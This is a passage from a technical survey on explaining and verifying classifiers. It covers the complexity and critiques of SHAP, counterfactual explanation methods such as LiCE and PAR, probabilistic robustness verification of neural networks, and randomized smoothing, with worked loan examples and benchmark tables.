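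Marzouk and colleagues proved that interventional and baseline SHAP can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and forests that add up their trees' outputs, even if the features follow a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a hidden state influences each feature's value and can change from one feature to the next. The two-group circuit is a simple case in which the state, the applicant's group, never changes. Conditional SHAP remains intractable for the same classifiers and distributions. Popular programs such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP usually compute interventional scores, so the result could allow such programs to handle a wider range of distributions.

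Even baseline SHAP is intractable to compute for forests that decide by majority vote. The proof represents a logical formula with m clauses as a forest. Each clause gets a tree that votes yes if the clause is true and one additional feature is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so a majority requires all m clause trees to vote yes. If the reference input is all zeros and the explained input is all ones, the additional feature gets a positive score exactly when some values of the formula's variables make it true.

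### Chains of small tables

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends exact interventional SHAP to a larger family of models. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, and a tensor network represents a huge tensor as many small, connected ones. Computing SHAP for tensor networks in general is #P-hard. It becomes tractable when the model and the feature distribution are both tensor trains, which are networks whose small tensors form a single chain.

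These chains can represent decision trees, additive forests and linear models, as well as all the hidden Markov distributions from the earlier paper. The calculation can also run in parallel, and with polynomially many processors, its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

The same paper examines neural networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1. Computing exact SHAP values for these networks is intractable even with a single hidden layer. But if the width, the number of neurons per layer, has a fixed limit, the computation takes polynomial time regardless of the number of layers. The polynomial's exponent can grow with the width unless the neurons' activation thresholds are also limited. Networks in everyday use tend to be wide, so the result mostly shows that width is the obstacle to explaining them exactly.

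### Credit for features that play no part

Applicant (0,1,1) is refused, and the only sufficient reason is having no income. SHAP gives Income a score of −0.57 but also gives LowDebt and LongHistory 0.03 each. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no sufficient reason, and they object to any method that gives such a feature a nonzero score.

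The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose a lender charges 5% interest to anyone with collateral. Without collateral, members pay 4% and non-members pay 8%. A member with collateral pays 5% because of the collateral alone, so membership is irrelevant. Yet if all four combinations are equally likely, the average rate is 5.5%, and this member's SHAP scores are 0 for collateral and −0.5 for membership. Collateral scores 0 because it lowers the expected rate by half a percentage point if it is revealed first and raises it by the same amount if it is revealed second.

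Huang and Marques-Silva found similar reversals in classifiers with yes/no outputs by computing exact Shapley values and sufficient reasons from complete tables of inputs. They report that these reversals are common. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with arbitrarily many variables.

One defence of SHAP is that the two methods measure different things. If the bank knows nothing else about an applicant, learning that they have low debt raises the probability of approval from 0.51 to 0.60. The positive score for LowDebt reflects this increase and doesn't imply that the refusal depended on the debt. This defence seems right for the loan example, but it is less reassuring for the interest rate, where a score of 0 could easily lead someone to think that collateral doesn't matter.

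Another reply is to switch between the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP, but this changes none of the scores in these two examples because the versions are identical when features are independent. Marzouk and colleagues note that researchers introduced alternatives to the conditional version mainly to deal with its shortcomings.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure based on all of a decision's sufficient reasons, which gives irrelevant features a score of 0 and relevant ones a nonzero score. It requires a list of those reasons, which can be exponentially long. They also argue that any score that respects relevance in this way is unlikely to be computable in polynomial time for deterministic and decomposable circuits, for which SHAP is tractable. The tensor paper states that it studies SHAP because the method is widely used and that it does not aim to defend SHAP's foundations.

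SHAP scores therefore summarize reasonably well how the classifier's expected score changes as features become known. Sufficient reasons are better for finding out what a decision depended on.

### Realistic ways to flip a decision

A rejected applicant may care more about what to do next than about the reasons for the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input, usually the one nearest to the original, that would receive the other decision. It specifies both the features to change and their new values, whereas a contrastive explanation specifies only the features.

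The nearest input that flips a decision may describe a person who is unlikely to exist. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice to get more education without getting any older.

A probabilistic circuit can measure how realistic a suggestion is. Applicant (1,0,0) can get the loan by changing either LowDebt or LongHistory. Under the two-group circuit, 24% of applicants are (1,1,0) and only 6% are (1,0,1), so reducing the debt is the more plausible suggestion. These percentages describe the applicant population, not whether this person can pay off the debt.

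Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, build such a circuit into the search. Their method, LiCE, gives a mixed-integer solver linear constraints that keep unchangeable features fixed and require the decision to flip. Users can also set a minimum plausibility, or choose how to balance plausibility against closeness.

Multiplication isn't linear, so LiCE works with logarithms, which turn the circuit's products into sums. Logarithms don't simplify the sum nodes, so LiCE replaces each sum with its largest term, the shortcut that gave 0.2025 instead of 0.24 for (1,1,1). This approximation never overstates the probability, so a suggestion that meets the minimum probability under it also does so under the exact circuit. At a sum node with m inputs, the approximation understates the value by at most a factor of m.

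The main example is a rejected loan application from the German Credit dataset. Several existing methods shorten the loan by a year or more, one cuts the amount to less than a third, and one doubles it. Most of these methods change at least five features. An optimizer without the circuit keeps the amount, shortens the loan by one month and changes three features in total. LiCE also stays close to the original application but chooses a likelier combination of values, and it changes only one feature besides the amount and duration.

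However, Němeček and colleagues cite research in which users preferred counterfactuals that were close to the original input over more plausible ones.

### Training a network to give advice

LiCE solves a new optimization problem for every applicant, which can be slow. *PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) instead trains a neural network once to propose changes for everyone. The method looks for the input that is most probable among accepted people, subject to limits on what may change and the requirement that the classifier accept the input.

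PAR first learns one probabilistic circuit for accepted people and another for rejected people. For each changeable feature, a network then outputs a probability for every possible value. Training rewards proposals that the classifier accepts, that are likely under the first circuit and unlikely under the second, and that change few features. Circuits are convenient here because a program can compute exactly how a small change in the network's output affects a proposal's probability. An optional local search then undoes unnecessary changes or, if the classifier still rejects the proposal, looks for a change that leads to acceptance.

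Sabu and colleagues compared PAR with LiCE and several other methods on census records (Adult) and two credit datasets, German Credit and GMSC. The times below are medians per suggestion and exclude training.

| Dataset | Method | Decisions flipped | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | LiCE | 92.0% | 2.9 | 17.7 |
| Adult | PAR | 93.6% | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Adult | PAR with local search | 98.5% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
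| German Credit | LiCE | 99.1% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| German Credit | PAR | 95.4% | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| German Credit | PAR with local search | 100% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| GMSC | LiCE | 6.1% | 5.2 | 122.5 |
| GMSC | PAR | 85.7% | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| GMSC | PAR with local search | 99.2% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

PAR is much faster, and the local search is well worth the extra second. On German Credit, though, LiCE's suggestions change a third as many features and are much closer to the original application. LiCE flipped only 6% of decisions on GMSC, which is odd because it requires the decision to flip. It may often have found no solution, or the test may have used a different approval threshold. Only one of the seven older methods in the comparison flipped more than half the decisions on that dataset.

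PAR's suggestions also had better plausibility scores on all three datasets, but the scores are hard to compare across methods. PAR sorts every continuous feature, such as income, into a few intervals and ignores changes within an interval, while the other methods use the original values. Each method's plausibility and success at flipping decisions are measured by a model of the kind of data that method uses.

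Another experiment removed parts of the training objective. When training no longer rewarded proposals for being accepted by the classifier, the network's proposals still flipped 87% of decisions on Adult, where resembling accepted people is apparently almost enough to be accepted. They flipped only 5% on German Credit. A person can look like a typical successful applicant and still be refused, so a plausible suggestion needs checking against the classifier.

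PAR needs retraining whenever the list of unchangeable features is different. That is a drawback for personal advice, because applicants may differ in whether they can move house or work longer hours.

### Advice that survives imperfect execution

People rarely follow advice exactly. Someone told to earn €30,000 may earn only €29,500, and a counterfactual that barely crosses the approval threshold would then fail. Liao and colleagues search for the nearest input that stays approved under every deviation up to a chosen size. Their program proposes a candidate, finds the worst deviation from it, adds that deviation to the constraints and repeats the search.

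Their classifier is a Bayesian network with continuous features, each normally distributed around a weighted sum of its parents. The distance measure accounts for correlations, so raising education and age together can count as a smaller change than raising education alone. The permitted deviations use the same measure.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, instead use explanations that guarantee the new decision for a whole group of inputs. For applicant (1,0,0), such an explanation is "reduce your debt and keep your income". The bank will then approve the loan whatever happens to the applicant's credit history.

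A program finds these explanations in two familiar steps. It first finds a change that flips the decision, here from (1,0,0) to (1,1,0), and then a sufficient reason for the new decision, here Income and LowDebt. The features in that reason that differ from the original input are the ones to change, and the other features in the reason are the ones to keep. This method requires neither a distance nor a feature distribution, so it does not favour realistic suggestions. In tests on boosted trees and neural networks, the explanations generally required no more changes than those of popular methods that guarantee the decision for only a single input.

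## How can the chance that noise flips a neural network's decision be bounded?

An eight-row table is enough to calculate the exact probability, 0.891, that applicant (1,1,1) stays approved despite random errors. Compilation also gives exact answers for small networks whose inputs are a few hundred black-and-white pixels. Most neural networks are larger and take continuous inputs, so verifiers usually compute lower and upper bounds on the probability instead.

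Let X be the input after random noise, and let f(x) be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. The rival loses as long as f(X) is positive, so the question is whether

P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η

for a required probability η, such as 0.95. If there are several rivals, one can bound the probability of losing to each and add the results. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that computing such probabilities exactly is #P-hard, because Marzari and colleagues' counting problem is a special case. But a yes/no answer only needs a bound on the right side of η.

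### Sampling noisy inputs

The simplest approach is to draw many noisy copies of the input, run the network on each and count how often the decision stays the same. This works for any network, even if its weights are unknown, and the number of copies needed does not depend on how many features the input has. Sampling is also the basis of randomized smoothing, a method for building robust classifiers.

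The random samples might be unrepresentative, however, so the result always comes with a confidence level. At 99.99% confidence, a network that violates the requirement has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound". For critical uses such as medicine and flight, they prefer bounds that hold with certainty.

Rare failures take many samples to detect. If noise flips the decision with probability p, then N independent noisy copies all keep the original decision with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For 99.99% confidence, this must be at most 0.0001, so N has to be about 9.2 / p.

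| Failure probability to rule out | Noisy copies needed, all of which must survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | 180 |
| 0.1% | 9,206 |
| 1 in a million | 9.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9.2 billion |

At 10,000 copies per second, the test for one failure in a million takes 15 minutes, and the test for one in a billion takes almost 11 days. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of copies. A network that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true failure probability is one in ten million, ten times better than a requirement of one in a million, there is a 60% chance of at least one failure among 9.2 million copies, and the tester then has to draw more.

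### Replacing the network with straight lines

Analytical methods use the network's weights instead of samples. Most neurons add up weighted inputs and pass the total through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a network with one input and one such neuron could compute g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x), where x follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The output is positive exactly when x is below 1, so the true probability of a positive output is 0.841.

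In a larger network, nobody can read off the answer like this, but straight lines can still bound it:

1. Limit x to the range from −3 to 3, which covers 99.7% of the distribution.
2. On this range, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and the line 0.5x + 1.5, so g(x) lies between −0.5 − 0.5x and 1.
3. The lower line is positive when x is below −1, which has a probability of about 0.16. The upper line is always positive.

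The true probability is therefore between roughly 0.16 and 1. A better choice of lines can narrow this range. For example, ReLU(x) is also never below x, so using x instead of 0 as the lower line for ReLU would reduce the upper bound from 1 to 0.84.

Linear bound propagation bounds a whole network f between two linear functions of the input, one never above f and one never below it. It first puts two lines around every neuron whose total could be positive or negative. Neurons whose totals can't change sign need no approximation. It then works backwards from the output until the bounds depend only on the input.

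Verifiers originally used these linear functions for worst-case guarantees. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, noticed that the same functions give probability bounds almost for free. If the noise is Gaussian, a weighted sum of it is Gaussian too, so the probability that a linear function is positive has a simple formula. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ε in size, then

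P(f(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖²))

where a holds the weights of the lower linear function, ‖a‖² is the sum of their squares, and μ is the function's value at the undisturbed input, which must be positive.

This can certify more noise than a worst-case analysis because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose the function gives 784 pixels the same weight w. In the worst case, every pixel changes by ε in the harmful direction and the function drops by 784wε. With random noise, the drop is less than about 120wε with probability 99.99%.

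Weng and colleagues measured the largest noise per pixel that each analysis could certify, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR). The table shows averages over ten images:

| Network | Worst case | Survives with probability 99.99% | Survives with probability 5% | Gain from worst case to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 79% |
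| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 34% |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 16% |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 11% |

The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a confidence is the guaranteed probability that the noise leaves the decision unchanged, not a confidence level from sampling. Lowering it to 5% barely increases the certified noise. The main obstacle to certifying more noise is therefore the gap between the linear functions and the network, which widens as the noise grows and tends to widen with each layer.

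The guarantee is weaker for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. Weng and colleagues limit its standard deviation to a third of ε, so that 99.7% of it stays within ε. That percentage applies to a single pixel. If 784 independent pixels all have the maximum standard deviation, only about 12% of noisy images stay within ε at every pixel, and the linear functions are not guaranteed to be valid for the rest.

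### Splitting the input space

Boetius and colleagues tighten the bounds by cutting the input space into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every feature. Bound propagation may show that the decision holds throughout a box or flips throughout it. The total probability of the boxes where it holds is a lower bound on the chance that the decision holds. Subtracting the total probability of the boxes where it flips from 1 gives an upper bound. The program then splits the undecided boxes and repeats. This is branch and bound, the strategy that Choi and Van den Broeck used to trim classifiers.

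For g(x), cutting the range from −3 to 3 in half and then repeatedly halving the undecided part gives these bounds:

| Cut at | What the cut settles | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | g is positive from −3 to 0 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 1.5 | g is negative from 1.5 to 3 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 0.75 | g is positive from 0 to 0.75 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| 1.125 | g is negative from 1.125 to 1.5 | 0.77 to 0.87 |

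The program can answer "yes" after the third cut if η is 0.75, and "no" after the fourth if η is 0.9. The closer η is to the true probability, the more cuts the program needs, and if the two were equal, it might never finish.

The program works on the most probable undecided boxes first, because settling them narrows the bounds most. It processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor and uses quick estimates to choose which feature to split a box along. The noise or feature distribution can be any model that gives the probability of a box directly, including mixtures and Bayesian networks. For correlated Gaussian noise, one can generate the noise from independent values and treat that calculation as an extra first layer of the network.

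The same bounds can verify fairness. Suppose a lender's approval rate for a disadvantaged group must be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. If the program bounds the first rate between 0.45 and 0.50 and the second between 0.50 and 0.55, the ratio is at least 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82, so the requirement holds even though neither rate is known exactly.

Boetius and colleagues tested robustness on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons. Their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method that gives equally certain results. It also took less than a minute on fairness problems that an older fairness verifier could not solve in 15 minutes.

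### Splitting neurons

Images are harder to cut into boxes, because cutting each of 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits neurons instead of inputs. It divides a problem into two cases, one where the value entering a neuron's ReLU is negative and one where it is not, so the ReLU is linear in each case.

In the tiny network, this also means splitting at x = 0. For negative x, g(x) is 1, which is positive, so this half contributes 0.5. For other x, g(x) is 1 − x, which is positive up to x = 1 and contributes 0.341. The total is the exact answer, 0.841. Box splitting needs smaller and smaller boxes near the boundary at x = 1, whereas here solving 1 − x = 0 gives the boundary directly.

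In a larger network, the program repeatedly takes the case with the widest gap between its bounds and splits it by the sign of another neuron. Once no neuron in a case can change sign, the network is linear there and the bounds are equal. The program therefore finishes eventually, but the number of cases can double with each neuron, and a network may have thousands of neurons.

Two versions of the method split neurons in different orders. One finishes each layer before moving to the next, so it never has to approximate the total of the neuron it splits. The other ranks neurons by how much a split should improve the bounds, but skips those whose sign is too uncertain under the current approximation. The first did better on fully connected networks and the second on convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across an image.

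Wang and Tsiotras compared both with Weng and colleagues' linear bounds and with Boetius and colleagues' input splitting. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within two minutes on several standard benchmarks, with η = 0.95:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Linear bounds only | Input splitting | Neuron splitting, by layer | Neuron splitting, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10 | 92 | 48 | 48 |
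| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| SafeNLP (language) | 30 | 35 | 42 | 99 | 100 |
| ReLUSplitter (MNIST) | 784 | 19 | 19 | 100 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49 | 7 | 52 | 57 |

Input splitting can be the best choice when a network has only a few inputs, though not always, as the control tasks show. Neuron splitting is clearly better with about 30 or more. Linear bounds alone solved fewer problems but took less than 0.2 seconds on average, so it makes sense to try them first.

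The size of the network also matters. On CIFAR networks with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, splitting by layer solved every problem in an average of 7 seconds. On the largest convolutional network for the same images, which has four layers of 32 channels, even the ranked version solved only a third of the problems.

The comparison may underrate input splitting, which was designed to process many boxes in parallel. Wang and Tsiotras let it process only four or eight at a time in most tests, the same number as their own method. Each image problem also compared the network's decision with only one randomly chosen rival class, so a positive answer doesn't mean the decision holds against every other class.

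Sampling also came back into these experiments. In theory, neuron splitting gives certain bounds, but calculating the probability that high-dimensional noise satisfies many linear conditions can be slow. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated the probability for each case from N = 100,000 samples. The chance of a wrong "yes" is then at most

exp(−N m² / (2V + 2m/3))

where m is the amount by which the estimated lower bound exceeds η, and V adds up p(1 − p) over all cases with probability bound p. With a single case and η = 0.95, the risk is practically zero for m = 0.01 but about 1.3% for m = 0.002. If the confidence is below 99.99%, the program keeps going until it reaches that level or runs out of time. More than 99.5% of the solved problems reached it.

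This gives up the main advantage over plain sampling. At η = 0.95 and 99.99% confidence, testing as few as 180 noisy images can settle the question. The experiments show that neuron splitting narrows the bounds faster than input splitting on large inputs, but they don't show it beating sampling. To do that, it would need a problem that requires exact probabilities or has failures too rare to sample.

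### Choosing better places to cut

Input splitting wastes effort if it cuts through regions where the decision never changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to find better cuts:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and run the network on random points in it.
2. If some points are safe and others unsafe, favour points whose outputs are close to the boundary between the two.
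3. Fit a regression tree, which is a decision tree that predicts a number, to the outputs. Its branches divide the box into smaller boxes that roughly follow the boundary.
4. Use linear bound propagation to check which of the smaller boxes are entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

The samples only influence where the program cuts, so an unlucky draw costs time but can't make the bounds wrong.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, which tracks how sets of inputs move through a network and works only on ReLU networks. The rocket lander in the table is a simulated controller with 9 inputs and 5 layers of 20 neurons. "Undecided" is the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

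| Problem | Undecided, Li and colleagues | Seconds | Undecided, ProbStar | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, tightest of nine | 0.015 | 47 | 0.063 | 316 |
| ACAS Xu, loosest of nine | 0.076 | 386 | 0.086 | 465 |
| Rocket lander, tightest of four | 0.079 | 13 | 0.357 | 117 |
| Rocket lander, loosest of four | 0.652 | 34 | 0.715 | 141 |

The new method was faster and gave tighter bounds on all these problems, but an interval 0.65 wide is of little use. The interval is this wide because the program stops once every undecided box has a probability of at most 0.001, and hundreds of such boxes can remain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes still grows rapidly as inputs are added, which remains a problem for their method.

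In Li and colleagues' tests, ordinary branch and bound did not finish any of the nine ACAS Xu problems within two hours. This is consistent with the 21 seconds that Boetius and colleagues report, because the two teams tested different problems. Li and colleagues also used a basic version that always cuts the longest side of a box, and Boetius and colleagues found that a more selective rule worked better in practice.

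Li and colleagues' method finished on all nine networks when a smooth activation function replaced ReLU, taking 1 to 22 minutes for each. Basic branch and bound reached the 30-minute limit on seven of them.

### One language for many properties

Most of these tools handle one type of model or a narrow range of questions. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, propose a common language for neural networks, decision trees, forests and combinations of them. Weighted model integration extends weighted counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the cases that make a logical formula true, to formulas that also contain linear inequalities over continuous numbers. For each consistent combination of true and false conditions, a program integrates the probability density over the matching region. It then adds up the results:

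WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx

Here Δ is the formula, w is the density, and μ runs over the regions where Δ is true. The probability of a property Γ given a condition Δ is WMI(Γ AND Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w).

Suppose the bank records a debt ratio r between 0 and 1 instead of LowDebt and counts debt as low if r is below 0.5. If r has the density 1.8 − 1.6r, 70% of applicants still have low debt. The bank can now calculate the probability of approval for someone with an income and a debt ratio of at most 0.6. Among people with an income, 79.2% meet this limit. The 70% with low debt are all approved, and so are half of the remaining 9.2%, who have the long history they need. The probability of approval is therefore (0.70 + 0.046) / 0.792 = 0.94.

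A ReLU neuron can be written in this language as an if-then rule, so a whole network becomes one long formula. For robustness, Δ requires the input to be close to the original and Γ requires the decision to be the same. Fairness compares two conditional probabilities. Some properties need two copies of the model. For example, to check that a higher wage never lowers a predicted income, the program compares the outputs for two inputs that differ only in the wage. The feature distribution can itself be a learned model, such as a probabilistic circuit.

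Morettin and colleagues show why several properties are worth checking. They trained two small networks to predict from working hours, experience and hourly wage whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year. One learned from fair data and the other from data with lower wages for women. Both were about 90% accurate. The network trained on biased data was more robust to exaggerated claims of experience. It also correctly learned that income rises with each feature, while the network trained on fair data did not follow this pattern for one feature in about 20% of the input space. But the network trained on biased data was also much less likely to give women a positive prediction, although sex was not among its inputs.

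This generality requires a lot of computation. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons can create a separate region, and just counting the regions is #P-hard. The regions are also irregular, flat-sided shapes, and even their volumes become hard to compute as the number of inputs grows. Boxes avoid this second problem because their probabilities are easy to calculate.

The robustness experiments used a network with only 3 inputs and 3 layers of 32 neurons. Checking whether noise of up to 0.1 flips a decision with a probability above 10% took 276 seconds on average. Bound propagation reduced this to 71 seconds by identifying neurons that can't change sign. At a noise level of 0.2, the decisions that failed the test took 84 minutes on average. Examining the search space piece by piece and stopping once the failures exceeded 10% cut this to 46 minutes.

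Morettin and colleagues also checked whether a forest could replace the network by computing how often the two disagree near a given input. Tools built for a single type of model can't make this comparison. With noise of up to 0.1, each case with too much disagreement took about 50 minutes to check. For now, the method is best suited to small models with mixed data and unusual requirements.

### When logic follows the network

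A neuro-symbolic classifier uses neural networks to recognise concepts and an explicit logical or probabilistic model to derive the answer from them. Verifying only the networks does not establish that the whole classifier is robust, because a small change in a concept's probability can change the answer.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, give the example of a self-driving car. One network looks at a camera image and estimates the probability r of a red light and the probability c of a car in front. Another estimates the probability b that the vehicle should brake instead of accelerating. The safety rule is that it must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. A compiled circuit computes the probability that the rule holds:

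b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c)

For r = 0.6, c = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the result is 0.724. A decision to trust the system on this image is robust if the result stays above 0.5 under every permitted change to the pixels.

Suppose those changes can move r between 0.5 and 0.7, c between 0.7 and 0.9, and b between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur when every probability is at one end of its range. Here the formula's exact range is 0.612 to 0.83, but with n concepts there can be 2ⁿ combinations to check.

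If the rule is still a logical formula, each combination also needs a weighted count of the cases that satisfy it. Manginas and colleagues conclude that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, the same level as NP^PP. The connection with E-MAJ-SAT, used earlier to show that short explanations are hard to find, shows why. If the first k probabilities range from 0 to 1 and the others are fixed at 0.5, the highest possible value is above one half exactly when some setting of the first k variables makes the formula true for most settings of the rest.

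Compiling the formula once makes each count fast, but it is still necessary to search over combinations. Manginas and colleagues avoid this search with interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each operation from the ranges of its inputs. In the example, this gives a range of 0.606 to 0.86. The range is slightly too wide because the calculation treats b and 1 − b as if they varied independently, but its bounds are still guaranteed to hold, and the lower bound is above 0.5.

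A compiled circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so it can become the last part of the neural network. Existing verification software can then carry bounds from the pixels to the final answer in a single run.

One experiment tested a system that adds handwritten digits. The table shows the percentage of sums certified as robust when each pixel can change by up to 0.001. Both methods use interval arithmetic for the neural network, but one calculates exact bounds through the circuit.

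| Digits to add | Exact bounds through the circuit | Interval arithmetic throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 76.7% |

The approximation causes very little of the decline here, most of which comes from requiring more digits to be robust at once. If 95.2% of single digits were robust, one would expect 90.6% of pairs and 78.2% of groups of five to be robust, which is close to the results.

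Exact bounds quickly became impractical to compute. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the exact method could not verify a single sum of five digits within 72 hours. A leading exact verifier needed 314 seconds per image for the digit-reading network alone.

Manginas and colleagues also tested the driving rule on real camera images of 240 × 320 pixels, with two six-layer networks. Verification took 0.09 seconds per image and certified 96.8% of images for changes of up to 0.00001 per colour value, 82.6% for 0.0001 and none for 0.001. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The networks may be more robust than these results show, because interval arithmetic becomes less precise with every layer.

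The system reasons with probabilities, but these certificates cover every permitted change and use no noise distribution. They establish adversarial robustness, and the system's decision on an image without a certificate might still stay the same under almost all random noise. Boetius and colleagues' program builds on the same bounding software, so in principle it could add a noise distribution to the combined network and circuit. But each driving image has 230,400 inputs, and in Wang and Tsiotras's tests, input splitting failed on most problems with convolutional networks and only 3,072 inputs.

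## How can robustness and explainability be built into a classifier?

A network that fails a robustness test needs to be improved or replaced. Options include adding a voting step around the existing network, changing how it learns, and using it only to recognise simple concepts, from which an explicit model derives the class.

### A worst-case guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input, g makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs f on each copy and returns the most common class.

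Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives against an attacker. Suppose that under the noise f returns the most common class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Then g gives the same answer for every change to the input that is shorter than

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared feature changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

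A probability can give a guarantee because changing the input only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and the old and new distributions overlap. The attacker does best if all of f's errors lie beyond a flat boundary and the change points straight at it. With two classes, a change of length t then reduces the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − t/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, it falls from 0.9 to 0.68 at t = 0.4 and reaches 0.5 at t = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only p₁ and p₂ are known about f.

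The formula is exact if the boundary is flat. In the version of the bank's rule that uses a debt ratio, an applicant with an income and a short credit history is approved if the ratio is below 0.5. For such an applicant with a ratio of 0.3, if noise with σ = 0.1 affects only the ratio, 97.7% of the noisy copies are approved and R = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is the distance to the threshold. Smoothing leaves this rule unchanged, but for a neural network the smoothed classifier g can differ from f, and the guarantee applies only to g.

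### What smoothing costs

For a large network, p₁ can only be estimated. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. They use one minus this bound as the upper bound on the runner-up's probability. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, the number of copies limits the radius. In that case, with σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

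Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying it without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but g gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close.

The noise also makes g less accurate. For each radius, the table uses the noise level that certified the most images:

| Radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise σ |
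|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1 could alter one colour value by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. The network must also work despite the added noise, which is much larger than the changes the noise protects against. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor performance of many smoothed classifiers to networks that handle noise badly. Other researchers remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before passing the image to f.

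Smoothing is still a leading method. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art in robustness certification because it works with large networks of any design. *LipNeXt* (2026) objects that up to about 0.1% of certificates may be false, which is too many for some security uses, and that each image needs thousands of network runs or more. *LipNeXt* instead limits how quickly a network's output can change with its input, which gives guarantees that hold with certainty, and aims to scale this approach to billion-parameter models. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make smoothing faster, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs.

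Using fewer samples takes less computation but gives weaker certificates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 200 noisy copies per certificate. The measured robustness to attacks exceeded the certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the small sample. But the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap. The two percentages also have different denominators, since only the one for certified accuracy includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

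### Training against most disturbances

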